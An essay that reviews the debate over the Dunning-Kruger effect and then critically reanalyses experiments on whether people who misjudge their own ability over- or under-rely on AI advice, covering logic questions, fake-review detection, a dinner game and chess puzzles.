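Motives may still affect what people sincerely believe. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, had people solve visual puns, then varied how relevant the task seemed to their self-image before asking how they had done. Low scorers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. The manipulation came after the puns, so it could not have changed how well people solved them. Some of the overestimation therefore seems to come from wanting to have done well, which neither statistical artifacts nor a lack of skill would explain.

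### The shape of the relation

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested whether self-ratings were more scattered among low scorers, and whether the line relating self-ratings to scores was flatter among them (a curvature test). The scatter test can miss a lack of insight. If low scorers know nothing about their own ability and all assume they are slightly above average, their self-ratings will be close together. The curvature test would catch this case, because the line would be flat among low scorers.

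The 2020 paper found neither uneven scatter nor much curvature, so it became a main support for the artifact view. Hiller argues that the even scatter probably came from how the paper converted self-ratings to an IQ scale. Gignac (2024) returned to the question in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, using polynomial regression, which can fit a curve, and LOESS regression, which fits the relation separately around each score. The paper's subtitle gives the conclusion as "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". The website Clearer Thinking describes that segment as a small group with very low IQ scores.

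*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) found the effect using several measures of ability from a nationally representative British study of people born at the same time, and reported that it differed by gender. This need not contradict Gignac, because a large sample can reveal a real bend in the line that makes little difference to most people's self-ratings.

### Modelling how people work out their scores

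The most detailed test of the two psychological explanations is by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They model a test-taker as someone who starts with an expectation about their own ability, notices how each question seems to go, and updates the expectation by Bayes' rule. The chance of getting a question right depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

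P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

with an adjustment for lucky guesses. But people may be wrong about whether they got it right. If ε is the chance of misjudging an answer, then

P(thinks it is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × (1 − P(right))

With ε at 0, people always know whether they were right, and with ε at 0.5 they might as well toss a coin.

As in Moore and Healy's account, people's estimates shift toward what they expected, so even people who judge every answer correctly will overestimate their score after doing badly on a test and underestimate it after doing well. More optimistic expectations raise everyone's estimates. A larger ε makes estimates depend less on the score, which flattens the line.

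Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In one, ε is the same for everyone, so low scorers have no special difficulty. In the other, ε falls as the share of right answers rises, as the Dunning-Kruger explanation requires. The versions' predictions differ most for people with extreme scores, so the researchers needed a far larger sample than Kruger and Dunning's. They recruited online workers and gave them grammar and logic questions from the original studies. Later researchers reused some of these questions to study people working with ChatGPT.

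| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Best-fitting ε if equal for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting ε if it depends on score: no answers right | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Best-fitting ε if it depends on score: all answers right | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Jansen and colleagues calculated that the data from both tests were millions of times more probable under the version in which low scorers judge their answers less well. A curve also fitted the estimates better than a straight line. But when they sorted people into quarters, the two versions looked almost alike, which helps explain why smaller studies could not determine which version was right.

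The evidence that ε varies with score is strong, but the difference is small. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1.0% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. In grammar, the fitted ε is about 0.43 for someone with 5 right answers out of 20 and 0.38 for someone with 15. Both are much closer to 0.5, which is equivalent to judging each answer by a coin toss, than to 0, which means always knowing whether an answer is right. According to the model, nearly everyone was poor at judging their answers, and low scorers were slightly worse.

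Luck may also account for some of the curve. Each question had five options, so someone who guessed throughout would get 4 out of 20 on average. Differences among the lowest scores are largely luck, and people's self-estimates could not be expected to follow them. That would make the curve flatter at the low end even if everyone had equal insight into their own performance. Jansen and colleagues allow for guessing in how people judge themselves, but they use the score itself as their measure of ability.

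It is also unclear from the model exactly what low scorers do wrong. They might be unable to recognize their errors, or they might recognize them but revise their opinion of themselves too little. These explanations are hard to distinguish because, as Jansen and colleagues note, changing how firmly people hold their initial expectations has effects similar to changing ε.

*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) proposes a rival model with no psychological factors, in which the limits of the grading scale produce the whole effect. The model treats a student's prediction as their actual grade plus random error, and replaces any prediction below 0 or above 100 with a random point within the scale.

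Magnus and Peresetsky tested their statistical model of the Dunning-Kruger effect on 665 students in Moscow who predicted their grade in a statistics exam after finishing the first of its two parts. A prediction within 3 points earned a bonus point. The model's curve matched the average predictions almost perfectly, and they concluded that the effect is a statistical artifact that does not reflect human nature.

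Their own numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. The random errors need a standard deviation of about 30 points to match the curve that closely, but the actual differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. When Magnus and Peresetsky fitted the model to the individual predictions, they got errors of about that size, but the curve then fitted less well among high grades. With errors that small, a student with a grade of 20 should predict about 21 on average, so the limits of the scale would matter little except near the ends. Errors as large as 30 points would also show that students knew little about how they were doing.

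### Asking about each answer

All the tests so far infer people's insight from a single guess about a whole test. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured insight directly and registered their plan before collecting the data. The participants, 151 current and former university students, did puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern from two options. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their score and rank.

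McIntosh and colleagues found the Dunning-Kruger pattern even though they measured skill with separate puzzles. Skill correlated with overestimation at −0.57 for ranks and −0.43 for scores. Low performers were also worse at discrimination, measured with meta-d′, which correlated with performance at 0.66.

This fits Kruger and Dunning's argument that solving a problem and checking the answer take the same knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues then tested whether low performers also made poorer use of the information they had. They divided meta-d′ by d′, the corresponding measure of how well people solved the puzzles, and found that this ratio was unrelated to performance.

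McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis to estimate how much these differences contributed to overestimation, splitting the correlation between skill and overestimation into separate routes. For ranks, the route through puzzle performance was −0.68, while the routes through discrimination and general confidence together came to +0.14. Low performers' weaker discrimination therefore did not contribute to the pattern, and they regard the Dunning-Kruger explanation as refuted.

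The result is less decisive than that, because overestimation is the estimate minus the performance, and performance will dominate the analysis whenever people's estimates follow it only loosely. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that *differences* in discrimination cause the pattern on these puzzles, but it does not show that people had a good idea of how they had done. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.47 with their scores.

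Low performers were also less confident than high performers. The weakest gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, roughly what the strongest gave their own wrong answers. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriate. But a rating of 2 on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain" does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so the ratings cannot show whether low performers were overconfident.

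### Failures that people did not notice

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), Dunning answers his critics partly with examples that don't involve subtracting scores. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed a test. Only 3 of them realized it at first, and only 17 after watching a video of themselves.

The first number is weaker evidence than it seems. If every student had assumed they had passed, everyone who failed would have been wrong and everyone who passed would have been right, even if they all had the same insight. The number after the video is more informative because nineteen students watched themselves fail and still did not recognize it, which suggests that they did not know what good resuscitation looks like.

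Dunning's other examples point to false beliefs. In a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least. Regression to the mean cannot produce that result by itself, because if self-ratings rose even slightly with knowledge, the people who rated themselves highest would know more than average.

Dunning also describes a question about how much £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. People who think money grows by the same amount each year answer £200 and are quite sure, while people with no theory of how it grows realize they don't know. Dunning and his colleagues found the pattern strongest where people held such misconceptions. McIntosh and colleagues accept that a mistaken idea of a task may make incompetent people confident, but consider such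 cases special. An important part of the remaining disagreement is how common these cases are outside the laboratory.

### Where the dispute stands

Luck on the test can't plausibly explain the whole pattern, since the pattern remains when researchers measure skill separately. Researchers disagree about how much low scorers' poorer insight adds to a general tendency to guess near a typical score. The large studies suggest poorer insight adds little on ordinary tests, though it may add much more where people confidently hold a false belief.

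Recent work has not settled the question. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, combined their own data with simulations. They conclude, as quoted in the LessWrong post *You're probably overestimating how well you understand*, that two assumptions can typically reproduce the real patterns. One is that people place their skill closer to the average than it is, which may be rational if they have little evidence. *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from exams for poor self-insight. Low performers whose estimates were further off were more confident in those estimates, but they should have been unsure if they knew they were guessing.

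Nedelec, Dunkel and van der Linden (2025) used a twin study in *Heritability of metacognitive judgement of intelligence*. This method can estimate how far genes account for differences in how people judge their own intelligence, but a tendency to guess near the average could be as heritable as poor insight. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* announces a more direct challenge, a study in Psychological Review arguing that the usual claim that low performers are the most overconfident may be the wrong way round.

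### What the cause changes when the advice comes from an AI

Dunning argues that the effect is real however it arises and that "the quarrel is merely over what produces it". He is right about a single decision on advice, because people who overestimate themselves may refuse better answers whatever causes their error. The cause matters more when deciding how to help them.

Telling people their real scores could help even those who cannot see their own errors, because someone else has counted them. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann in which feedback improved self-estimates, particularly among the less skilled. The earlier experiments listed in *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* used quizzes and course exams, so they are weaker evidence about feedback at work.

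But people cannot tell from a total score which of their own answers to keep, and low scorers tend to be worse at judging that. Teaching them the skill could improve both their answers and their ability to check those answers.

Teaching matters most for people with a confident misconception. Someone who believes interest adds the same amount each year may accept that they are bad at financial questions in general and still reject an AI's answer of £265, because they feel sure about this one. They need to learn how compound interest works, or at least that their own answer of £200 is wrong.

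## Logic questions with a fallible adviser: the He, Kuiper and Gadiraju experiment

In 2023 He and colleagues published an experiment on whether people who overestimate themselves reject good AI advice. They also tested a tutorial that combined the two remedies for low scorers by showing people their mistakes and teaching them the task.

The idea for the experiment came from two earlier studies, which He (2025) describes in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral dissertation that also includes the experiment. In those studies, researchers used analogies to explain to people judging loan applications how accurate their AI adviser was. People still did not use the advice well, and the researchers suspected that participants overestimated their own ability to judge the applications. James Schaffer and colleagues had already found that people who considered themselves familiar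 with a task relied less on an AI.

### The questions, the advice and the tutorial

In the experiment, 249 adults recruited online answered logic questions with four options each. In one question, a physician says that doctors in her country prescribe much less ulcer medicine than doctors in two similar countries, and concludes that people in her country get fewer ulcers. Participants had to choose the statement that most strengthened her argument. The right answer is that a person with ulcers is as likely to get a prescription in her country as in one of the other two.

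Participants answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then a second batch of six. They first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned 10p for every right final answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju made the AI's advice right on four questions in each batch of six and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, with four groups of 62 or 63 people. Two groups received the tutorial during the four middle questions. After giving each final answer, they saw the correct one, and if they had been wrong, they also read why it was correct and why theirs was not. The AI was wrong on two of these questions, so the tutorial also showed them its mistakes. The other two groups answered the same questions without feedback. One group with the tutorial and one without it also saw explanations of the AI's advice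 throughout, which highlighted the phrases that had mattered most in a language model's reasoning.

After each batch of six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly "after receiving AI advice". He, Kuiper and Gadiraju subtracted the real number from the estimate and called people overestimators if the result was positive, underestimators if it was negative, and accurate if it was zero.

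He, Kuiper and Gadiraju used five measures of reliance. Two of them, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, show how often people follow the AI, whether or not it is right. The other three take into account whether the person or the AI was right. Among these, low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

### Overestimators followed the AI least

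Participants got 57% of their final answers right over the two batches, but would have got 67% by copying the AI every time. The table shows the first batch, before anyone had seen the tutorial.

| Average in the first batch | Underestimators | Accurate | Overestimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
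| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 101 overestimators switched to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, while the other two groups switched in about half. When the AI was right and the overestimators were wrong, they accepted its answer only 27% of the time. He and colleagues concluded that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI, which lowers their accuracy.

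The underestimators did not over-rely on the AI, which goes against the idea that underestimating oneself leads people to accept wrong advice. They followed the AI about as often as the accurate group did, but kept far more of their right answers when it was wrong. They had the best results of the three groups and, at 72%, did better than the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju acknowledge that the people who estimated themselves accurately therefore did not make the best use of the advice.

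To connect these results with the Dunning-Kruger pattern, He and colleagues also compared the 63 participants who scored highest on the first batch with the 63 who scored lowest. Of the low scorers, 46 overestimated their score, compared with 7 of the high scorers. When they disagreed with the AI, low scorers switched to its answer 27% of the time, compared with 46% for high scorers. He and colleagues treated the low scorers as representative of people with the Dunning-Kruger effect and attributed their poor results to under-reliance.

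Later work has repeated the causal claim. The 2025 dissertation says the experiments confirm that misjudging one's own competence can cause under-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites the experiment as showing that people who overestimate their competence tend to discount advice they should have accepted.

### How refusing advice can turn someone into an overestimator

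The published figures don't support that claim, because the way people use advice helps determine which group they end up in. (This objection is a new analysis of the figures, not one taken from a published critique.)

Two people could each get two of the six questions right on their own and each expect to end up with four. If the first follows the AI on every question and gets four right, they count as accurate. If the second rejects all the advice and gets two right, they count as an overestimator. Both have the same ability and the same opinion of themselves, so the second person is an overestimator because they refused the advice, rather than having refused it because they were an overestimator.

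This is another form of the shared-score problem. The 1999 studies used the same test score to calculate both skill and overestimation. This experiment calculates overestimation from the score after advice, which also depends directly on reliance. Anything that makes people reject right answers from an AI, such as distrust of machines or a wish to finish quickly, will lower their scores and make them more likely to count as overestimators.

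A slightly larger example shows how much of the pattern this can produce. Suppose eight people each start with two right answers out of six. Four always follow the AI and finish with four right, and the other four never follow it and finish with two. In each group, one person expects a score of two, one three, one four and one five.

| Expected score | Follows the AI and scores 4 | Refuses the AI and scores 2 |
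|---|---|---|
| 2 | Underestimator | Accurate |
| 3 | Underestimator | Overestimator |
| 4 | Accurate | Overestimator |
| 5 | Overestimator | Overestimator |

In the example, three of the four overestimators refuse the AI's advice, compared with one of the two accurate people and neither of the underestimators. Average accuracy is 67% for underestimators, 50% for accurate people and 42% for overestimators. The order is the same as in the experiment (72%, 61% and 45%), even though people's opinions of themselves have no effect on what they do with the advice in the example.

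In the example, underestimators always follow the AI, but in the experiment they switched no more often than the accurate group. Real people can also earn a high score, and so become underestimators, by answering well without help or by being lucky. The underestimators' good results are therefore no better as evidence than the overestimators' bad results, and don't show that it is safe to underestimate oneself.

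With only six questions, luck also affects which group a person falls into. Someone who knows that they get half of such questions right on average, and so estimates three, will get exactly three right only 31% of the time. Otherwise they will count as an overestimator or an underestimator.

The published averages also suggest that much of the difference between the groups arose after the advice appeared. The agreement fraction includes both the questions on which a person agreed with the AI from the start and those on which they switched to its answer. If overestimators' first answers matched the AI's on about 40% of questions, and they switched on 32% of the rest, they would agree on 59% in the end, as reported. The same calculation for underestimators also gives initial agreement of about 40%. This is approximate because it uses group averages, but it suggests that the two groups initially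 disagreed with the AI about equally often, and that overestimators disagreed more at the end because they switched less. They estimated their scores only after giving their final answers.

Sorting people into high and low scorers does not solve the problem, because He and colleagues sorted them by their accuracy after advice. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored four out of six, which is above average, and was very unlikely to be in the bottom quarter. That quarter therefore must have contained few people who followed the AI closely. Some people in it may have been quite good at logic but bad at using advice, which is not what Kruger and Dunning meant by unskilled.

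In the table, overestimators had a relative self-reliance of only 0.27, which taken at face value means that they usually gave up right answers for wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overestimators cling to their own answers, and with the fact that they switched in only a third of disagreements.

The way the measure works may explain it. The AI was wrong on only two questions in each batch, so a participant who got both of those wrong at first had no right answer to keep. He and colleagues do not explain how they scored such participants. If they scored these participants as zero, the low figure for overestimators may mainly reflect how few right answers overestimators had to keep. If they excluded these participants, overestimators really were more likely to accept wrong advice, and over-reliance was part of their problem.

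People may still have rejected advice because they thought highly of themselves. That would produce the same averages, and both processes may have been at work. The experiment does show that people who made poor use of the advice often failed to notice how badly they had done, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on users to report when an AI is not helping them.

### What the tutorial did

The tutorial could have provided better evidence, because He and colleagues assigned participants to it before the participants answered any questions. If it improved self-estimates and thereby reliance, that would support the causal claim. But in their main analysis, they include only people who received the tutorial and compare their results before and after it.

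Of the 124 people who received the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their score on the first batch of questions. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions on that batch and 1.14 on the second. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe the tutorial as highly effective at improving self-assessment.

Most of this improvement could have happened without a tutorial. The 87 were selected because their estimates for the first batch were wrong, and 37 people whose estimates were exactly right were left out. With those 37 counted as zero, the average error of all 124 people on the first batch was about 1.17 questions. If errors were entirely due to chance, the 87 would be expected to average about 1.17 on the second batch too, and they averaged 1.14. Errors are probably not all chance, since some people are more optimistic than others. The tutorial may therefore have helped, but this comparison cannot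 show how much.

Next came reliance and accuracy. The table covers the 37 underestimators and 50 overestimators who received the tutorial.

| Average | Underestimators before | Underestimators after | Overestimators before | Overestimators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
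| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Overestimators improved a little, but none of their gains met the study's significance threshold, which He and colleagues had made stricter because they were testing four hypotheses. Underestimators got much worse. He and colleagues inferred that the tutorial tends to help overestimators and can harm underestimators.

Regression to the mean predicts the same thing. Underestimators had probably been luckier than average on the first batch and overestimators unluckier, so underestimators' accuracy should fall on new questions and overestimators' should rise. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from 27 percentage points to 4.

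Any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions would add to the effect. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju matched the sets for difficulty using the answers of only six people in a pilot study, and chose at random which set each participant saw first. Participants who got the harder set first would have been more likely to look as if they overestimated themselves and then to improve.

Regression does not explain everything in the table. It should leave the two groups' average about the same, but their combined accuracy fell from about 57% to 53%. The groups also swapped places on relative self-reliance, which regression alone would not cause. Fatigue, chance or a harmful effect of the tutorial could be responsible, and relative self-reliance is a very noisy measure when each participant has at most two cases.

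He and colleagues offer two explanations for the underestimators' decline. One is that the tutorial showed these people they were better than they had thought, and some overcorrected and came to feel superior to the AI. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The tutorial may have triggered this by showing participants that the AI could be wrong.

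Both explanations imply that underestimators should have followed the AI less after the tutorial. But they switched to the AI's answer in 47% of disagreements before the tutorial and 48% after it, and their final answers agreed with the AI's slightly more often. Average trust in the AI among people who received the tutorial also barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. After the tutorial, the underestimators were right less often when they followed the AI, as one would expect if part of their early success had been luck.

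He and colleagues report that the more an overestimator's self-assessment changed, the more their accuracy changed, with a correlation of −0.77. They take this to mean that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy. But the real score is again part of both measures. If everyone had given the same estimate both times, the correlation would have been exactly −1. If estimates had changed at random, by as much as scores did, it would have been about −0.71. A correlation of −0.77 is therefore weak evidence that correcting people's self-estimates made them more accurate.

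The comparison least affected by these problems is between everyone who received the tutorial and everyone who did not. On the second batch, He and colleagues found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The strongest sign of an effect was in relative AI reliance, where the p-value was 0.031, above the significance threshold of 0.0125. The explanations had no significant effect either, and most people who saw them rated them only slightly or very slightly helpful.

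He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, and that these effects cancelled out. This is possible, but they infer the two effects from the before-and-after comparison, which would look much the same if the tutorial had done nothing. The experiment was also only large enough to detect moderate or larger effects, so it could have missed a small overall benefit.

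### What the public data could settle

The paper does not report how overestimators who received the tutorial compared with those who did not. The comparison is possible because 51 of the 101 overestimators were in the groups without the tutorial and also answered a second batch of questions. If their accuracy also rose by about five points, the tutorial did not cause the rise. The same comparison for underestimators would show whether the tutorial harmed anyone.

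Other researchers could run this check, because the team has released its data and code as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2025). But with about 50 people on each side, they could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 12 percentage points or more. That would be enough to test the underestimators' 18-point fall, if the group sizes were similar, but not the overestimators' 5-point rise. The code should also show how the team scored people who had no right answers to keep.

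The data might also allow a fairer test of whether self-estimates affect reliance. Participants' first answers show how accurate they were without help. Researchers could therefore compare equally accurate people who did not receive the tutorial, and check whether those with higher self-estimates on the first batch followed the AI less on the second. Using the estimate itself, rather than the estimate minus the score after advice, would avoid counting people as overestimators because refusing advice on the first batch lowered their scores.

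Still, no reanalysis can show how participants judged themselves before seeing the advice, because they gave their estimates only afterward.

### When people think too little of the AI

People may also refuse good advice because they underrate the adviser. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 participants about both themselves and the AI. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, in two batches of ten, answering before and after the AI's advice. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch, but participants did not know this.

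After each batch, participants estimated how many of the AI's ten answers were right and how many of their own were right after advice. On average, they estimated the AI's score at 5.8, more than two below its actual score. They estimated their own at about 6.5, and their actual average was 6.4. As a group, they judged their own results well but wrongly thought they were doing better than the AI.

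Low scorers underrated the AI the most.

| Average estimate in the first batch, out of 10 | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's right answers (really 8) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| The participant's own right answers after advice | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Random guessing would get about five reviews out of ten right, so people in the bottom quarter thought, on average, that the AI was no better than chance. Anyone who believes that has no reason to take its advice, however low they rate their own ability. If researchers asked these people only about themselves, they might attribute refusals to overconfidence when the cause was a low opinion of the AI.

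He and colleagues suggest that underrating the AI and overrating oneself may together create an illusion of superiority over it. They connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect but say more work is needed to establish whether underrating the AI contributes to it.

The two errors may well have the same cause. Nobody told participants during the first batch which answers were right, so they may have judged the AI partly by how often it agreed with them. Suppose the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Someone who is right on 70% of the reviews will agree with an AI that is right on 80% of them about 62% of the time. Someone who is right on only half will agree with it half the time. If both trust their own answers and count every disagreement as the AI's mistake, the first will estimate that the AI gets 6.2 out of ten right, and the second will estimate 5. The weaker participant rates the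 AI lower because they mistake more of their own errors for the AI's.

But a low opinion of the AI could also have caused the low accuracy, because the researchers sorted participants by their accuracy after advice, as they did in 2023. People who thought poorly of the AI from the start would have rejected more of its right answers and been more likely to be in the bottom quarter. The team has published this study's data too, as *User Interaction Dataset for Hypertext 2024 paper "To Err Is AI!"*, so it may be possible to sort people by their first answers instead.

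Participants in the 2024 study rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, before and after the advice. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points when the AI agreed with their first answer and fell by an average of 0.42 when it disagreed. Self-estimates given after a batch of advice, like those in the 2023 experiment, are therefore likely to reflect the advice as well as people's earlier view of their own ability.

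The study's main purpose was to test a training exercise called debugging. Between the two batches, 177 of the participants examined eight reviews in which the AI had highlighted the words that pushed its answer toward fake or genuine. They corrected the highlights, said whether the AI's answer was right, and then learned whether they were correct. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews. The other 57 participants judged the same reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

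The researchers hoped that an exercise in examining the AI's errors would help people judge it more accurately, but participants who did the exercise underrated the AI about as much afterwards as before. They switched to its answers in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early on made people less willing to rely on it. However, the exercise may not have caused the drop, because the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between people who did it and people who did not.

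## Three further tasks: a dinner game, chess puzzles and aircraft identification

Three other experiments relate people's use of AI advice to what they know or what they think of themselves, but participants did not estimate their own accuracy in any of them. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) asked people how familiar they were with a type of game. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asked people solving chess puzzles how confident they were. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) measured how much people knew about AI.

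| | Dinner game | Chess puzzles | Aircraft identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 529 online workers | 100 people | About 9,000 adults in nine countries |
| Main measure of the person | Self-rated familiarity with such games | Self-confidence after each puzzle | Knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI |
| Measure of reliance | Choices that matched the advice | Accepting or rejecting the AI's move | Switching answers, whether the advice was right or wrong |
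| Quality of the advice | Best choice in 60% to 78% of rounds | Right on 80% of puzzles and later 20%, or the reverse | Right about half the time |

Familiarity and confidence are different from misjudged accuracy. Someone who has played chess for twenty years may call herself very familiar with chess puzzles and correctly expect to solve a third of them. Someone else may have little confidence but still overestimate himself, expecting to solve half and solving a quarter. A familiarity rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with the share of puzzles solved, so to know whether people misjudge their accuracy, researchers need an estimate and a real score on the same scale.

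The dinner game gives indirect evidence on whether people who overestimate themselves reject good advice, and the chess puzzles give indirect evidence on whether people who underestimate themselves accept bad advice. The main result of the aircraft experiment is not relevant to either question.

### The dinner game

In the Diner's Dilemma, three people repeatedly eat out together and split each bill equally. Each orders a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. If all three order hotdogs, each gets 20 points, and if all three order lobster, each gets about 13. Someone who orders lobster while the others order hotdogs gets 24. Lobster earns more in any single round, whatever the others order, but hotdogs can earn more over many rounds if the others respond by ordering hotdogs too.

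Participants played three games of 55 to 60 rounds with two simulated diners, who usually copied the participant's last order but sometimes ordered differently. How often they ordered differently changed between games, so lobster was the best order in the first and third games and hotdog was the best in the second.

Participants could get a recommendation from a program called the Dining Guru by moving the mouse over it. Schaffer and colleagues gave different people different versions, which recommended the optimal dish in 78%, 68% or 60% of rounds. Participants chose the optimal dish 59% of the time. On average, they would have done at least as well by always following even the worst version.

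Before playing, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I am familiar with the Diner's Dilemma." After some training, they took an 11-question quiz on the rules and the best orders. People who called themselves more familiar with such games tended to do worse on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.30.

They also used the Guru less. In a statistical model that accounted for quiz scores, each additional standard deviation of familiarity was associated with about 7 percentage points less use of the advice, which averaged 33%. But they reported more trust in the Guru afterward, where Schaffer and colleagues had expected less. The researchers suggest that these people were being polite, or that they thought the Guru was good but believed they could do better.

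The second explanation fits the idea that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. The design also avoids the main problem with the logic-question study, where refusing advice could itself make someone an overestimator. Here people rated their familiarity before they saw any advice, and the researchers measured skill with a separate quiz.

But a habit of agreeing with statements could produce the same results. Participants reported both familiarity and trust on seven-point agreement scales, so people with this habit would score high on both. If they also paid less attention, they would do worse on the quiz and rarely consult the Guru. Schaffer and colleagues removed participants who gave the same answer to every question, but deliberately kept those who were only inattentive. Careless answers could therefore also cause the negative correlation between familiarity and quiz scores, which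 the researchers treat as a sign that the ratings measured a false sense of superiority.

It is also unclear how often participants rejected advice they had seen. Schaffer and colleagues counted someone as following the advice in a round if their order matched the Guru's latest recommendation. With only two dishes, a person ordering at random would match it about half the time, so an average of 33% suggests that rounds without a consultation counted as not following. People who called themselves familiar consulted the Guru less, so they may have lost points mainly by not asking for advice, rather than by comparing two answers and keeping the worse one.

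The measure also combines good advice with bad. A typical participant could lose many points by ignoring the best version of the Guru, but almost none by ignoring the worst. The single figure for familiarity covers all the versions, so it does not show how often people rejected correct advice.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the points the Guru predicted for each dish. The chart did not increase use of the advice overall. It raised use from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity with the task, but had no detectable effect on the other three quarters. Schaffer and colleagues concluded that rational explanations persuade only people who admit to knowing little about a task.

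Explanations made the most familiar quarter of participants less aware of what was happening in the game. During the second game, participants had to estimate how often they had cooperated and how the other diners responded to each dish, and in this quarter, those with explanations did worse. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias, or trusting technology too much, but the result shows that people knew less about the game, not that they accepted wrong advice.

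Another part of the experiment provides better evidence about over-reliance. Some participants had to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behavior before the Guru would advise them, and they followed the error-prone versions less than the flawless one. Participants whose Guru worked automatically did not. Entering estimates apparently helped people notice bad advice, but it did not make those who said they were familiar with the game use the Guru more.

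The effect of an AI's design may also depend on how expert its users think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI that sometimes declined to answer made users who thought they had little expertise less likely to accept its advice, but did not measurably affect their confidence in their own first answers. Reliance on AI can therefore change without a detectable change in self-confidence, which is a reason for caution about the chess experiment's conclusion.

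### The chess puzzles and the cycle of self-blame

Chong and colleagues tested whether experience with a good or bad AI changes people's confidence, and whether that change affects how they use its advice. In each of 30 chess puzzles, players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good it was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

At puzzle 20, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other (Chong and colleagues, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, 2022).

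Chong and colleagues concluded that players' confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also reported a vicious cycle. When a player accepts a bad move from the AI and the feedback shows that it was bad, they blame themselves instead of the AI and lose confidence in their own play. This makes them more likely to accept the next suggestion, which is probably bad too.

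The feedback makes such a cycle possible. Suppose a player's own first moves are good on half the puzzles and the AI's suggestions are good on a fifth. If she accepts every suggestion, she sees herself succeed only a fifth of the time and gets no feedback on the moves she gave up. If she treats this as her own record, she will think she is much worse at chess than she is. She could also learn from the same feedback that the AI is bad, so the cycle continues only if she blames herself too much.

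Some of that blame may be deserved. A player who accepts a bad move has failed to see that it was bad, so she can reasonably become less sure of her judgement. But she would be wrong to conclude that her own first moves are equally bad.

The experiment supports some parts of the cycle better than others. The researchers decided which group started with the poor AI, so a difference in self-confidence between the groups on the early puzzles can show that the AI's quality affects self-confidence. But they did not vary self-confidence separately from the AI's performance, so the finding that less confident players accepted more suggestions is only a correlation.

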